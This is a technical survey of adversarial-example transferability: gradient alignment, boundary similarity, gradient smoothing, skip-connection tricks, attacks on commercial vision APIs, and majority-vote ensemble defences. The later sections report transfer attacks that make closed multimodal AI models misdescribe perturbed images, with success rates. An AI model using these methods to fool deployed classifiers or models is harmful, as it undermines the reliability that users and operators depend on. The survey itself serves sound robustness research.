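Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into a formula. Near the original picture they treat the target's loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. The attacker may move the picture a Euclidean distance ε (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and does best on the source by spending all of it along the source's gradient g_s. The target's loss then rises by

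Δℓ = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

where ‖g_t‖ is the length of the target's gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a white-box attack it is 1, so the cosine is also the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer.

Take two networks, A and B, and a picture of two pixels. A's gradient is (2, 0), with length 2, and B's is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. The cosine between them is 0.6. Both networks give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.60, which is a loss of 0.51. Each makes an error once its loss passes 0.69, where the probability drops below one half, so the attacker needs a rise of 0.18. With ε = 0.5 the formula gives:

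| Attack computed on | Perturbation | Rise in A's loss | Rise in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Each attack fools the network it was computed on, but only the attack computed on B also fools the other network. The cosine between the two gradients is the same in both directions, and transfer differs because A's gradient is four times as long as B's.

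Two networks can differ in how easily they change their answer, even though their alignment is the same in both directions. This partly answers an objection from Wu and colleagues, who argue that similar decision boundaries can't explain asymmetric transfer because similarity is symmetric. FGSM allows another asymmetry because it moves along the signs of the source's gradient. The relevant cosine is therefore between those signs and the target's gradient, and it changes when the networks swap roles.

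On handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, Demontis and colleagues found that the cosine between the source's and target's gradients correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack. Depth does not appear in the formula, so it can affect transfer only by changing the length of the target's gradient or its angle to the source's.

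### Linearity and near-orthogonal gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave much like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations align with the networks' weights, and networks trained for the same task learn similar functions. If so, the cosine similarity between different networks' perturbations should be high, and depth should matter little as long as deep networks stay close to linear.

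Liu and colleagues found that this does not hold on ImageNet. The average cosine between the gradients of their three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet was 0.01 to 0.04, and they describe the gradients as almost orthogonal.

Two almost orthogonal directions can still be related. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in that many dimensions the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.003 of zero. A cosine of 0.03 is about ten times that, but a transferred step at that cosine has only 3% of the effect of a white-box step of the same length. By the formula, it would have to be 33 times as long to have the same effect.

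Attackers can make much larger changes than they need to fool the source network. Liu and colleagues fooled every source with an average root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, but those examples fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time. The examples that transferred well had changes about 15 to 19 times as large. That ratio is below 33, but the smaller changes weren't necessarily the smallest that would have fooled the source, and the straight-line approximation is poor over such distances anyway.

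The size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the result either. Random noise of about the same size left the five networks with 67% to 86% accuracy, whereas examples made with one step along another network's gradient left them with 7% to 25%. A small alignment, spread over very many pixels, apparently causes most of this difference.

### Shared decision boundaries

Liu and colleagues also drew the five networks' decision boundaries around one photograph of an anemone fish. They moved the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded each network's label throughout the resulting plane. The regions with the correct label nearly coincided across the networks, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets.

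VGG-16's correct region also contained a small hole where VGG-16 gave a wrong answer and the other networks did not. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only VGG-16. This would help explain why minimal perturbations transfer so badly, although it is only an illustration from one photograph and one plane.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distances between models' decision boundaries on the MNIST test set. Along the adversarial direction of a fully connected source network, the source's boundary was an average Euclidean distance of 1.64 from the image. The average distance between the source's boundary and the target's was 0.32 for an undefended target and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. On these averages, an attack has to go about 20% past the source's boundary to fool the undefended target and about 38%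 past it to fool the adversarially trained one. Their attacks had length 5, more than enough for both.

Tramèr and colleagues measured these distances along the source model's adversarial direction, so the distances can change if the source and target are swapped. The boundaries were much further apart when the source was a support vector machine (a classifier trained to find the widest gap between classes). The researchers attributed this to how their version handled ten classes.

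They also counted how many independent directions an attack can take. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the amount needed to fool the network. Then there are 5² = 25 mutually perpendicular directions in which a step of the same length raises it just enough. In general the number is

k = (ε · ‖g‖ / γ)²

rounded down, where γ is the necessary rise in loss (k can't exceed the number of pixels). The more such directions two networks have, the more likely it is that they share some.

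For a fully connected source on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions that fooled the source, 25 of which also fooled a deeper fully connected target. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only 2 transferred. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 46 levels. Both convolutional networks had four layers with learned weights, and they tested the fully connected pair only from shallower to deeper, so neither experiment isolates an effect of depth.

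If adversarial examples transfer because networks share decision boundaries, accuracy should matter more than depth. This fits LeNet, which is inaccurate and a weak source. It is less clear why two networks of nearly equal accuracy but different depth should differ as sources.

### The complexity of the source

Demontis and colleagues suggest why one source may be better than another. They trained two versions of several kinds of classifier on the 8s and 9s, one with weak regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and one with strong. They call the weakly regularised version more complex because it can fit its training data more closely. They trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated everything ten times.

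For each kind of classifier that they could attack with gradients, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. It was also the better source, even with only a fifth of the training data. The researchers relate this to how much a source's loss at a given picture varies when the source learns from a different sample:

V = E[ℓ²] − E[ℓ]²

where E is the average over training sets. If V is large, an attack may climb to a peak in the loss that exists only in that one trained copy. Simpler sources have smoother and more stable losses, and examples made on them also need larger changes before they fool the source at all.

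Both versions of the neural network had two hidden layers and differed only in regularisation, so the experiment doesn't show that depth acts like complexity. If it did, a deep network would be a poor source of adversarial examples and an easy target for them. In the ImageNet experiments, deeper networks were only sometimes poorer sources, and the deeper member of a family was usually the harder target.

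### Shared features

Separately trained networks may have related gradients because they learn the same patterns from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. An attack that disturbs such a pattern should fool every network that relies on it.

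According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features can account for much of the accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10, and that perturbations aimed at these features transfer. The paper also argues that these features rest on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, so they may be easier to interpret than the perturbations suggest.

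Tramèr and colleagues showed that a change computed from the data alone, without using any network, can lower the accuracy of several kinds of model. They shifted each of MNIST's 3s and 7s by a distance of 4 in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Their proof that such shifts transfer requires a network's hidden layers to roughly preserve the direction of the shift, and the convolutional network did not meet this condition.

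If networks share features, they should also make the same mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' two tests with one-step examples made on VGG-16, when two networks both made an error, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 43% of the time, far more often than chance would with 1,000 classes. Agreement was highest between ResNets. However, in a related test, the most common wrong label for four of the five networks was "jigsaw puzzle", so some of this agreement may come from the visible texture of large perturbations. Targeted examples made on a single network rarely transferred, with the other networks giving the intended label at most 5% of the time.

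In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples, as a counterexample, that fool their source network but do not transfer to others. Features that every network learns from the data can't explain these examples, which look more like quirks of one network.

Tramèr and colleagues produced a different failure of transfer by changing the data. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. The researchers then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this clue, but a quadratic one can, because the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. After training on the new pictures, both classifiers were accurate and still easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for one didn't fool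 the other.

On the feature account, depth matters only if it changes which patterns a network learns. This explanation fits LeNet's poor results, but it gives no particular reason to expect a 152-layer ResNet to differ from a 34-layer one.

### Alignment at the start of training

The adversarial directions of two networks can align before either network classifies better than chance. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after each training step. For two fully connected networks learning to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, the average angle fell from close to 90° to below 40° after one step on 128 images. Both networks still had an accuracy of 50%. One began to improve at the third step and the other at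 the tenth. A similar alignment appeared in convolutional networks, including VGG-11 on two classes of ImageNet.

BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90° from 180°, so an angle of 140° counts as 40°, even though a perturbation at 140° to the target's gradient would lower the target's loss. The experiment shows that the directions quickly become related, but not how often an attack would succeed.

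BenShmuel traces the effect to the first layer. After one training step, the weight changes of first-layer units in different networks were about 74° apart on average, compared with about 89° for random vectors. This is probably because each change is a weighted sum of training pictures, and pictures have a lot in common. The angle was 73.7° between two shallow networks, 75.9° between two deep ones and 74.0° between a deep and a shallow one, so depth hardly mattered at this stage. Some of the alignment in trained networks may therefore have little to do with the features that make them accurate.

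### Gradient noise and smoothing

The explanation most closely tied to depth is that deep networks have noisier gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues reported in 2017 that gradients in plain networks increasingly resemble white noise as depth grows, and that skip connections greatly slow this. Wu and colleagues build on that work. They suppose that accurate networks have the same broad loss shape but different small-scale variations, and that an attack wastes part of its perturbation budget on the source network's variations.

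A simple model makes the consequence clear. Let every network's gradient consist of a common part of length s and a noise part of length n, with the noise perpendicular to the common part and to the noise of every other network. In the first-order formula the target's gradient length then cancels out, which leaves

Δℓ = ε · s² / √(s² + n²)

where n is the noise of the source. A noisy source transfers badly to every target, and the target's own noise makes no difference. This is close to the pattern on MNIST, where the transfer rate fell steadily as the source got deeper but hardly changed with the depth of the target. On ImageNet, deeper targets were usually harder to fool, and the model has no explanation for that. It also implies that noisy networks are easier to fool in a white-box attack, whereas Su and colleagues found the deeper members of several families slightly harder to fool.

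If the noise differs from point to point, averaging should remove it. Wu and colleagues replace the gradient g(x) with

G(x) = average of g(x + ξ) over random ξ

where ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 levels. In the simple model with s = 1, averaging over 20 copies raises the effect of a source with n = 1 from 0.71ε to 0.98ε, and that of a source with n = 3 from 0.32ε to 0.83ε. The noisier source gains more.

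Wu and colleagues found that averaging over more copies steadily increased the cosine between the source and target gradients, both from VGG-13 to VGG-16 and from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13. For one picture, they also split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step along either one made ResNet-34 misclassify the picture. A small step along the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

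They then attacked with the averaged gradient on ImageNet, with a budget of 15 levels. The table gives transfer rates in per cent, without and with averaging:

| Target | Shallower source | Deeper source |
|---|---|---|
| | **ResNet-34** | **ResNet-152** |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.5 → 76.4 | 52.5 → 81.3 |
| VGG-13 | 53.8 → 74.8 | 47.7 → 71.1 |
| VGG-19 | 49.1 → 74.5 | 42.9 → 72.6 |
| | **VGG-13** | **VGG-19** |
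| DenseNet-121 | 24.1 → 49.2 | 27.1 → 57.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 25.1 → 54.1 | 27.6 → 60.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.3 → 33.5 | 16.7 → 41.6 |

The deeper source gained more in all six comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. Against VGG-19, for example, ResNet-152's disadvantage shrank from 6.2 points to 1.9. The noise account implies this result, but the extra gain from depth is small compared with the 19 to 33 points that every source gained.

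The two attacks also took different steps. The plain attack took 100 steps of one level, while the smoothed one took five steps of five levels with 20 noisy copies per step, so both computed 100 gradients. The difference in step size and number probably didn't produce the gains, because the smoothed attack was still ahead by about 20 to 32 points in other tests by Wu and colleagues, where both attacks took five steps of five levels.

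Noise doesn't fully explain why some source networks produce more transferable examples than others. Even with averaging, the VGGs remained much worse than the ResNets at fooling networks outside their own family. The deeper VGG was the better source both before and after averaging, even though VGGs have no skip connections to reduce the noise. On CIFAR-10, averaging also didn't help LeNet, whose one-step examples fooled ResNet-20 29.0% of the time without it and 28.7% with it. LeNet seems to be a poor source because it has learned a different function, which averaging can't change.

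### Gradients through skip connections

Skip connections give the attacker another way to change the source's gradient. A residual block multiplies the gradient that passes back through it by 1 + F′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and F′ from the layers inside the block. Dongxian Wu and colleagues found in *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) that adversarial examples transfer better if the attacker favours the skip connections. They do this by shrinking F′ with a factor γ between 0 and 1. For two blocks in a row the multiplier becomes

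(1 + γF₁′)(1 + γF₂′) = 1 + γ(F₁′ + F₂′) + γ²F₁′F₂′

Each term is one path back through the network, and the more blocks a path goes through, the more γ reduces it. Suppose three blocks each have F′ = 0.5. With γ = 1, the path that uses only skip connections supplies 30% of the total, and the path through all three blocks supplies 4%. With γ = 0.5, the shares are 51% and 1%. The source still uses all its layers to classify pictures, but its gradient comes mostly from short paths.

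Gu and colleagues list this as one way to modify a source network for a transfer attack. Another is to remove its nonlinear functions to make it more linear, which recalls Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Even if deep networks are far from linear, the more linear part of their gradient may be the part that other networks share.

The skip-connection result suggests that the long paths in a deep ResNet's gradient make it a weaker source, rather than the number of layers. This may also be why DenseNets, which have many direct connections between layers, are good sources on ImageNet despite having over 100 layers. The result is compatible with the noise account if noise builds up along the long paths, but better transfer doesn't prove that noise builds up there. The method can't be applied to VGGs, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

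### A bound from 2025

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, bring several of these ideas into one theorem. They treat the sources as draws from one probability distribution over networks and the possible targets as draws from another. The attacker's loss is low when an adversarial example works. Its expected value over the targets is at most the sum of three quantities:

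- the attacker's average loss on the sources actually used
- a penalty for sharpness, meaning how quickly that loss gets worse close to the adversarial example
- a penalty for the discrepancy between the two distributions of networks

The sharpness penalty gives a theoretical reason for smoothing, since Wu and colleagues' attack searches for examples that still work when noise moves them slightly. The discrepancy penalty is needed because standard bounds of this type assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 source and a vision transformer target, which differ in both architecture and training.

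Depth could affect two of the three quantities. If the loss is more irregular in deeper sources, the sharpness penalty rises with depth, and a shallow source is better against every target. If a difference in depth makes networks less alike, the discrepancy penalty rises with that difference, and the best source is about as deep as the target. The bound doesn't determine which effect is larger. It also concerns an average over many targets, so it can't predict the transfer rate between two particular networks.

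## Tests against commercial image-recognition services

An attacker who targets a commercial image-recognition service must choose a source network without knowing the target's design, depth or training images. The service's labels also differ from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* argues that laboratory tests probably overstate transfer, because their source and target networks usually learn from the same dataset. Tests on deployed services avoid that problem, but their results go out of date quickly because operators can replace the networks at any time.

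### Clarifai in 2016

In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai, which sells image classification. Earlier attacks on services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind were easier because the attacker controlled the training data.

Liu and colleagues first sent Clarifai 100 unaltered pictures and judged all the returned labels correct. They then sent 200 untargeted and 200 targeted adversarial examples, half of each kind made on VGG-16 and half on four networks at once. Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai. Among the targeted examples, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks received labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% and 18%, respectively, received a label close to the target label. In one successful attack, Clarifai gave the labels "window" and "wall" to a picture of a viaduct that had been altered towards "window screen".

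The researchers scored these answers by eye. The targeted examples made on four networks were also changed more than those made on one, with a root-mean-square change of about 31 levels compared with 24, so the extra sources may not explain the whole difference. VGG-16 was the only network they used as a single source, so the test does not show whether a source network's depth affects transfer.

### Scoring a service that returns many labels

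Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested how the source network's depth affects transfer to four services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and, on every service except Google's, classifying faces as male or female. For each task, they altered the same 200 pictures under 180 settings, making 36,000 adversarial examples. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 26 of 256 levels, and they admit that some of the noise was visible.

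A service may return a dozen labels for one picture, each with a confidence score. AWS labelled a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%), which would count as a mistake if only the top label were scored. Mao and colleagues therefore wrote a dictionary for each service, listing the labels they would accept for each class. They chose these from the labels the service returned for the unaltered pictures. They also ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, whose scores tend to be lower.

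An adversarial example counted as misclassified if no acceptable label for the true class remained above the threshold. It counted as matched if an acceptable label for the source network's wrong answer appeared. An image could meet both criteria or neither. For faces, the researchers took the answer with the higher confidence.

Both rates are shares of all the examples sent, so they can include pictures that the service would have got wrong anyway. This affects the rates themselves more than the comparison between sources, since every source network started from the same pictures. The dictionaries can also bias the rates, because if "Sports" is acceptable for a baseball, a service that fails to recognize the ball can still be counted as correct.

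### Separating depth from the other factors

The main analysis uses three source networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues trained each with and without pretraining on ImageNet, and on three versions of the training data: plain, augmented with distorted copies, and adversarial. With nine attacks, that makes 162 settings. Tested on four services, they yield 648 misclassification rates for objects. A linear regression then describes each rate as a sum:

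rate = service + pretraining + training data + attack + depth + error

For example, the term for Google is 23.5 percentage points, pretraining subtracts 1.8 points, and FGSM adds 7.3 points. The estimate for FGSM examples made on a pretrained ResNet with plain training data is therefore 29.0%. Using ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 adds 0.2 points.

Every combination of factors occurs equally often, so the depth term is simply the difference between two averages. The table gives those averages in per cent, worked out from the published coefficients:

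| Source | Objects misclassified | Women labelled male | Men labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 14.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

For objects, the depth coefficients are about 0.002 with standard errors of about 0.003, so depth is unlikely to have an average effect of more than about one percentage point in either direction. The matching rate also hardly changes with depth.

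For faces, the success rate falls with each increase in source depth, from about 7% for ResNet-18 to about two points lower for ResNet-50, which is a large relative drop. The size of the drop varies with training and target label. Among sources trained on plain data without pretraining, ResNet-50 is only 0.1 points worse than ResNet-18 at getting men labelled female, but with pretraining the gap is 2.7 points. For women labelled male, adversarial training appears to remove ResNet-50's disadvantage.

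### Does "non-monotonic" fit?

Mao and colleagues conclude that depth has a "non-monotonic" effect, meaning that a source of suitable depth beats both shallower and deeper ones. In both columns of results for faces, however, the shallowest source is best and the deepest is worst. The results for objects show no clear effect of depth. In slides from April 2022, Mao and colleagues say that their findings on objects also hold for faces, but the depth results differ between the two tasks.

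The evidence for a best depth comes from two further experiments on images of objects. In one, Mao and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 on their own computers, and ResNet-34 was a better source than both ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). In the other, they attacked the four services with pretrained VGGs. The misclassification rates estimated from the regression, averaged over services and attacks, were 14.0% for VGG-11 and VGG-13, 21.8% for VGG-16 and 13.9% for VGG-19.

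VGG-16's lead of almost 8 points is far too large to be sampling noise in the pictures, but it is weak evidence for an ideal depth. If transfer peaked at around 16 layers, VGG-13 and VGG-19, each only three layers away, should do somewhat better than VGG-11. Instead, those three networks are within 0.1 points of one another. The researchers also appear to have used only one trained copy at each depth, so the lead may come from something particular to that copy of VGG-16. Training several copies of each VGG would show whether it does.

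VGG-16's result also fits poorly with another of the paper's conclusions, that no architecture dominates, which was based on a comparison of VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-18. Their rates were similar. The networks in the two experiments may have been trained differently.

### Depth compared with the attack and the service

The next table shows how far apart the best and worst choice of each factor are, in percentage points:

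| Factor | Objects misclassified | Women labelled male | Men labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 16.8 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Attack | 12.8 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Source depth | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The range across attacks is wider than the range across depths by too much to be explained by there being nine attacks and only three depths. For objects, replacing ten-step PGD with one-step FGSM gains 7 points on its own. Adding the attack to the regression raises the explained variance from 66% to 90%, and then adding depth doesn't change it. For faces, adding depth explains about another 2% of the variance.

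The weakest attacks on object recognition were DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0, and BLB, an older method that also looks for small changes. Raising κ, the required gap between raw scores, did not reliably help. The gap between the source model's two highest class probabilities predicted much better than κ whether an example would fool a service.

Averaging over all nine attacks probably hides some of the effect of depth, since sources can hardly differ under attacks that barely transfer. The large perturbation budget may hide more of it. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues used no gradients and moved every pixel value up or down at random by the full 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns per picture until one fooled the source. Google misclassified 39.1% of these pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%, whereas the four services misclassified an average of about 21% of FGSM examples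 from the ResNets.

The comparison favours the random patterns because it leaves out pictures on which none of them fooled the source model. Mao and colleagues take the result as evidence that the total size of a change (its L2 norm) matters more than the largest change to any pixel. But the result also suggests that noise of this size damages pictures enough to confuse a service whichever source model is used. Such errors would make all source depths look alike, so the finding that depth made no difference for objects may not hold for smaller changes.

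It may not hold for newer attacks either. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that Mao and colleagues tested only attacks published before 2017. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks from 2018 to 2023 and included Google Cloud Vision among the targets. Some of the newer attacks are designed specifically to transfer, for instance by resizing the picture at random at every step. Zhao and colleagues found that one of the earliest of these beat later ones when each attack could use the same number of altered copies.

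### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Newer attacks have made ordinary convolutional sources much more effective. *S⁴ST* (2024) describes a targeted attack that rescales the picture while computing the change. The paper tests 500 adversarial examples on each of three services: Google Cloud Vision, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu. The services returned the target label 69.6% of the time on average when ResNet-50 was the only source, and 91.7% of the time with several sources. In a check with unaltered pictures, Baidu never returned the target labels.

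Mao and colleagues also used ResNet-50, but their average matching rates were only 3% to 10%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because *S⁴ST* counts a success whenever the target label appears in the returned list, and the services may have changed between the studies. Even so, the attack is a more likely reason for the increase than the source network's depth, because the same source network was available in both studies.

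*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports similar tests on Google Cloud Vision only. A related version of this attack succeeded 57% of the time with one source model and 70% with several, while a competing attack succeeded 35% of the time.

Some tests on commercial services are too small to rank attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested 60 pictures on Baidu Cloud, with Inception-v3 as the source model, and reported a lead of at least 5 percentage points (three pictures) over other attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows a few targeted successes on Google Cloud Vision, including a picture the service labelled "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89.

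Since 2025, many of the tests have moved to multimodal models, which take images and text and reply in text. *MMDT* (2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4V both with and without an attack, and that transfer to such models varied with the source. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) reran that attack on newer models. Its success rate ranged from 22% on GPT-5.4 to 54% on Claude Opus 4.8. The lower rates don't prove that models have become more robust, because the two studies used different settings.

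Jia and colleagues' own attack does better. It alters one picture by up to 16 levels so that a model describes it as if it were another. In August 2026 they tried it on five recent models with 1,000 pairs of pictures each:

| Model | Success rate, new attack | Success rate, older attack (MPCAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% |
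| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

The attack used five source models at once, most of them vision transformers, so the results can't be broken down by source depth. The study used GPT-4o to check whether the target model's descriptions of the altered picture and the intended one were similar enough to count as a success. This test seems to have been reasonably strict, since the weakest attack scored only 0.1% in the same study's tests on six slightly older commercial models.

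### Why an attack on a service fails

When an adversarial example fails against a service, the attacker sees only the returned labels and cannot tell whether the network was robust to the change or the service removed some of it first. Jia and colleagues tested the second possibility by processing the altered pictures before sending them to six commercial models. The attack success rate was 85.5% without processing, 80.3% after JPEG compression, and 60.5% after a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A service that applied similar processing internally would look more robust, regardless of its network.

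A service may also be an ensemble. If it returns a single combined list of labels, users can't tell from that list how many networks it contains or how they voted. Mao and colleagues' misclassification rates of 23.2% for Google and 6.4% for Aliyun therefore can't be attributed to a particular design or to voting. The two services also had different confidence thresholds, and the researchers warn against using their results to rank services.

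The only clear effect of depth was that ResNet-18 was the best source of adversarial examples for faces. Because the services don't disclose their networks, this has two possible explanations. Shallow networks may make better sources on that task, or the services may classify faces with fairly shallow networks that ResNet-18 matched most closely.

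## What a vote can and cannot correct

A defender who measures only how often an attack fools each member of an ensemble can't tell how often it fools the vote, because that also depends on whether the members fail on the same pictures.

### Three members and two classes

Suppose there are two classes, and an adversarial example fools each of three members with probability q. A majority vote fails when at least two members fail. If the members fail independently of each other, the probability of that is

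P = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

The first term covers the three ways for exactly two members to fail, and the second covers all three failing. At q = 40%, the vote fails on 35.2% of pictures, so it does better than any one member. At q = 70% it fails on 78.4% and does worse. The two cases meet at 50%, and adding members widens the gap on both sides:

| Members | Vote fails if each member fails 40% of the time | Vote fails if each member fails 70% of the time |
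|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 83.7% |
| 7 | 29.0% | 87.4% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 90.1% |

According to Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), adding independent voters drives a majority vote's failure rate toward zero if each voter fails less than half the time, and toward 100% if each fails more than half the time.

If all the members fail on exactly the same pictures, the vote also fails on those pictures and no others. Its failure rate is then q, whether there are three members or a hundred. For a case in between, suppose that the members all fail or succeed together with probability c and act independently otherwise. The three-member vote then fails with probability

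P = cq + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³)

Suppose three networks vote by majority, and each is fooled by a fraction q = 40% of adversarial examples. On a fraction c = 50% of the examples, the networks are either all fooled or all correct, and on the rest they are fooled independently, with the same 40% rate in both groups. The vote then fails on 37.6% of examples. Adding more networks can't bring the failure rate below cq, which is 20% here, because a vote can't correct an error that every member makes.

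Voting can also raise the failure rate when the attack fools each member less than half the time on average. Suppose that half the pictures are easy to attack and fool each member with probability 75%, and the other half with probability 5%. Each member then fails on 40% of pictures overall. If the members fail independently on any given picture, a vote of three fails on 84.4% of the easy pictures and 0.7% of the others, or 42.6% overall. With more members the rate approaches 50%, because the vote fails on nearly all the easy pictures. Condorcet's 50% threshold applies to each picture separately, so an average failure rate below 50% does not guarantee that voting helps.

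### What transfer rates leave open

The ImageNet experiment by Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, supplies rates for a realistic case. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-101 43.4% of the time, VGG-16 51.7% and DenseNet-161 35.8%. Suppose a defender lets these three targets vote. If they fail independently, at least two of them fail with probability

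P = q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃ = 40.4%

That is worse than DenseNet-161 alone. But there is little reason to expect the networks' errors to be independent, since all three receive the same perturbed picture.

Without that assumption, the three rates only set limits. Let N be the number of members that fail on a picture. Its average is 0.434 + 0.517 + 0.358 = 1.309, however the failures overlap. Let P now be the share of pictures on which N is at least 2. Those pictures alone contribute at least 2P to the average, so

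2P ≤ 1.309, which gives P ≤ 65.5%

For the lower limit, N is at most 3 on those pictures and at most 1 on the rest, so

1.309 ≤ 3P + (1 − P), which gives P ≥ 15.5%

Both limits can be reached. The next table shows four ways the failures could be distributed across 10,000 pictures, all with the same three transfer rates.

| Members that fail | Lowest limit | Independent | Nested | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
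| None | 0 | 1,755 | 4,830 | 3,455 |
| One | 8,455 | 4,203 | 830 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 3,239 | 760 | 6,545 |
| Three | 1,545 | 803 | 3,580 | 0 |
| **Vote fails (two or three)** | **1,545** | **4,042** | **4,340** | **6,545** |

In the nested case, every picture that fools DenseNet-161 also fools ResNet-101, and every picture that fools ResNet-101 also fools VGG-16. This is the greatest overlap the three failure rates allow, and the vote fails exactly as often as ResNet-101. The vote fails most often when every picture that fools any member fools exactly two, because then the other members never outvote a failure and no third failure falls on a picture the vote has already lost.

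Counting in this way does not always give the tightest limits. With rates of 90%, 10% and 10%, it gives an upper limit of 55%, but the vote can fail on at most 20% of pictures, because it fails only when at least one of the last two members does. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives the best possible limits for any number of events and any threshold. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits the upper limit to work by Rüger in 1978. For the three ImageNet rates, Salako's formulas give the same limits as counting, 15.5% and 65.5%.

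Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way in which three classifiers could each get 6 out of 10 objects right. Across the 28 possibilities, the accuracy of the majority vote ranges from 40% to 90%. The vote beats the 64.8% expected from independent classifiers in 12 of them, matches a single classifier in 11, and does worse than a single classifier in 5. The researchers could not tell which of the 28 are most likely in practice.

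Their list also shows that the overlap between each pair of members does not determine the vote's accuracy. In three of the 28 arrangements, every pair of classifiers is right together on four objects and wrong together on two, yet the vote's accuracy is 40% in one, 60% in another and 80% in the third. The same can happen with the ImageNet networks. Even if every pair failed independently, the vote could fail between 25.4% and 56.5% of the time, depending on how often all three fail together.

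A table of pairwise transfer rates therefore can't show whether this ensemble would do better than DenseNet-161 alone. Researchers could find out by recording which networks fail on each picture. This takes no extra computation because they already run every picture through every network.

### Many classes and ties

With 1,000 classes, two members that fail may predict different wrong classes. In an ensemble of three where the third member is right, the vote is then tied, and the correct class can still win. In an ensemble of ten, if three members are right and the other seven split two, two, two and one among wrong classes, the correct class wins with 30% of the votes.

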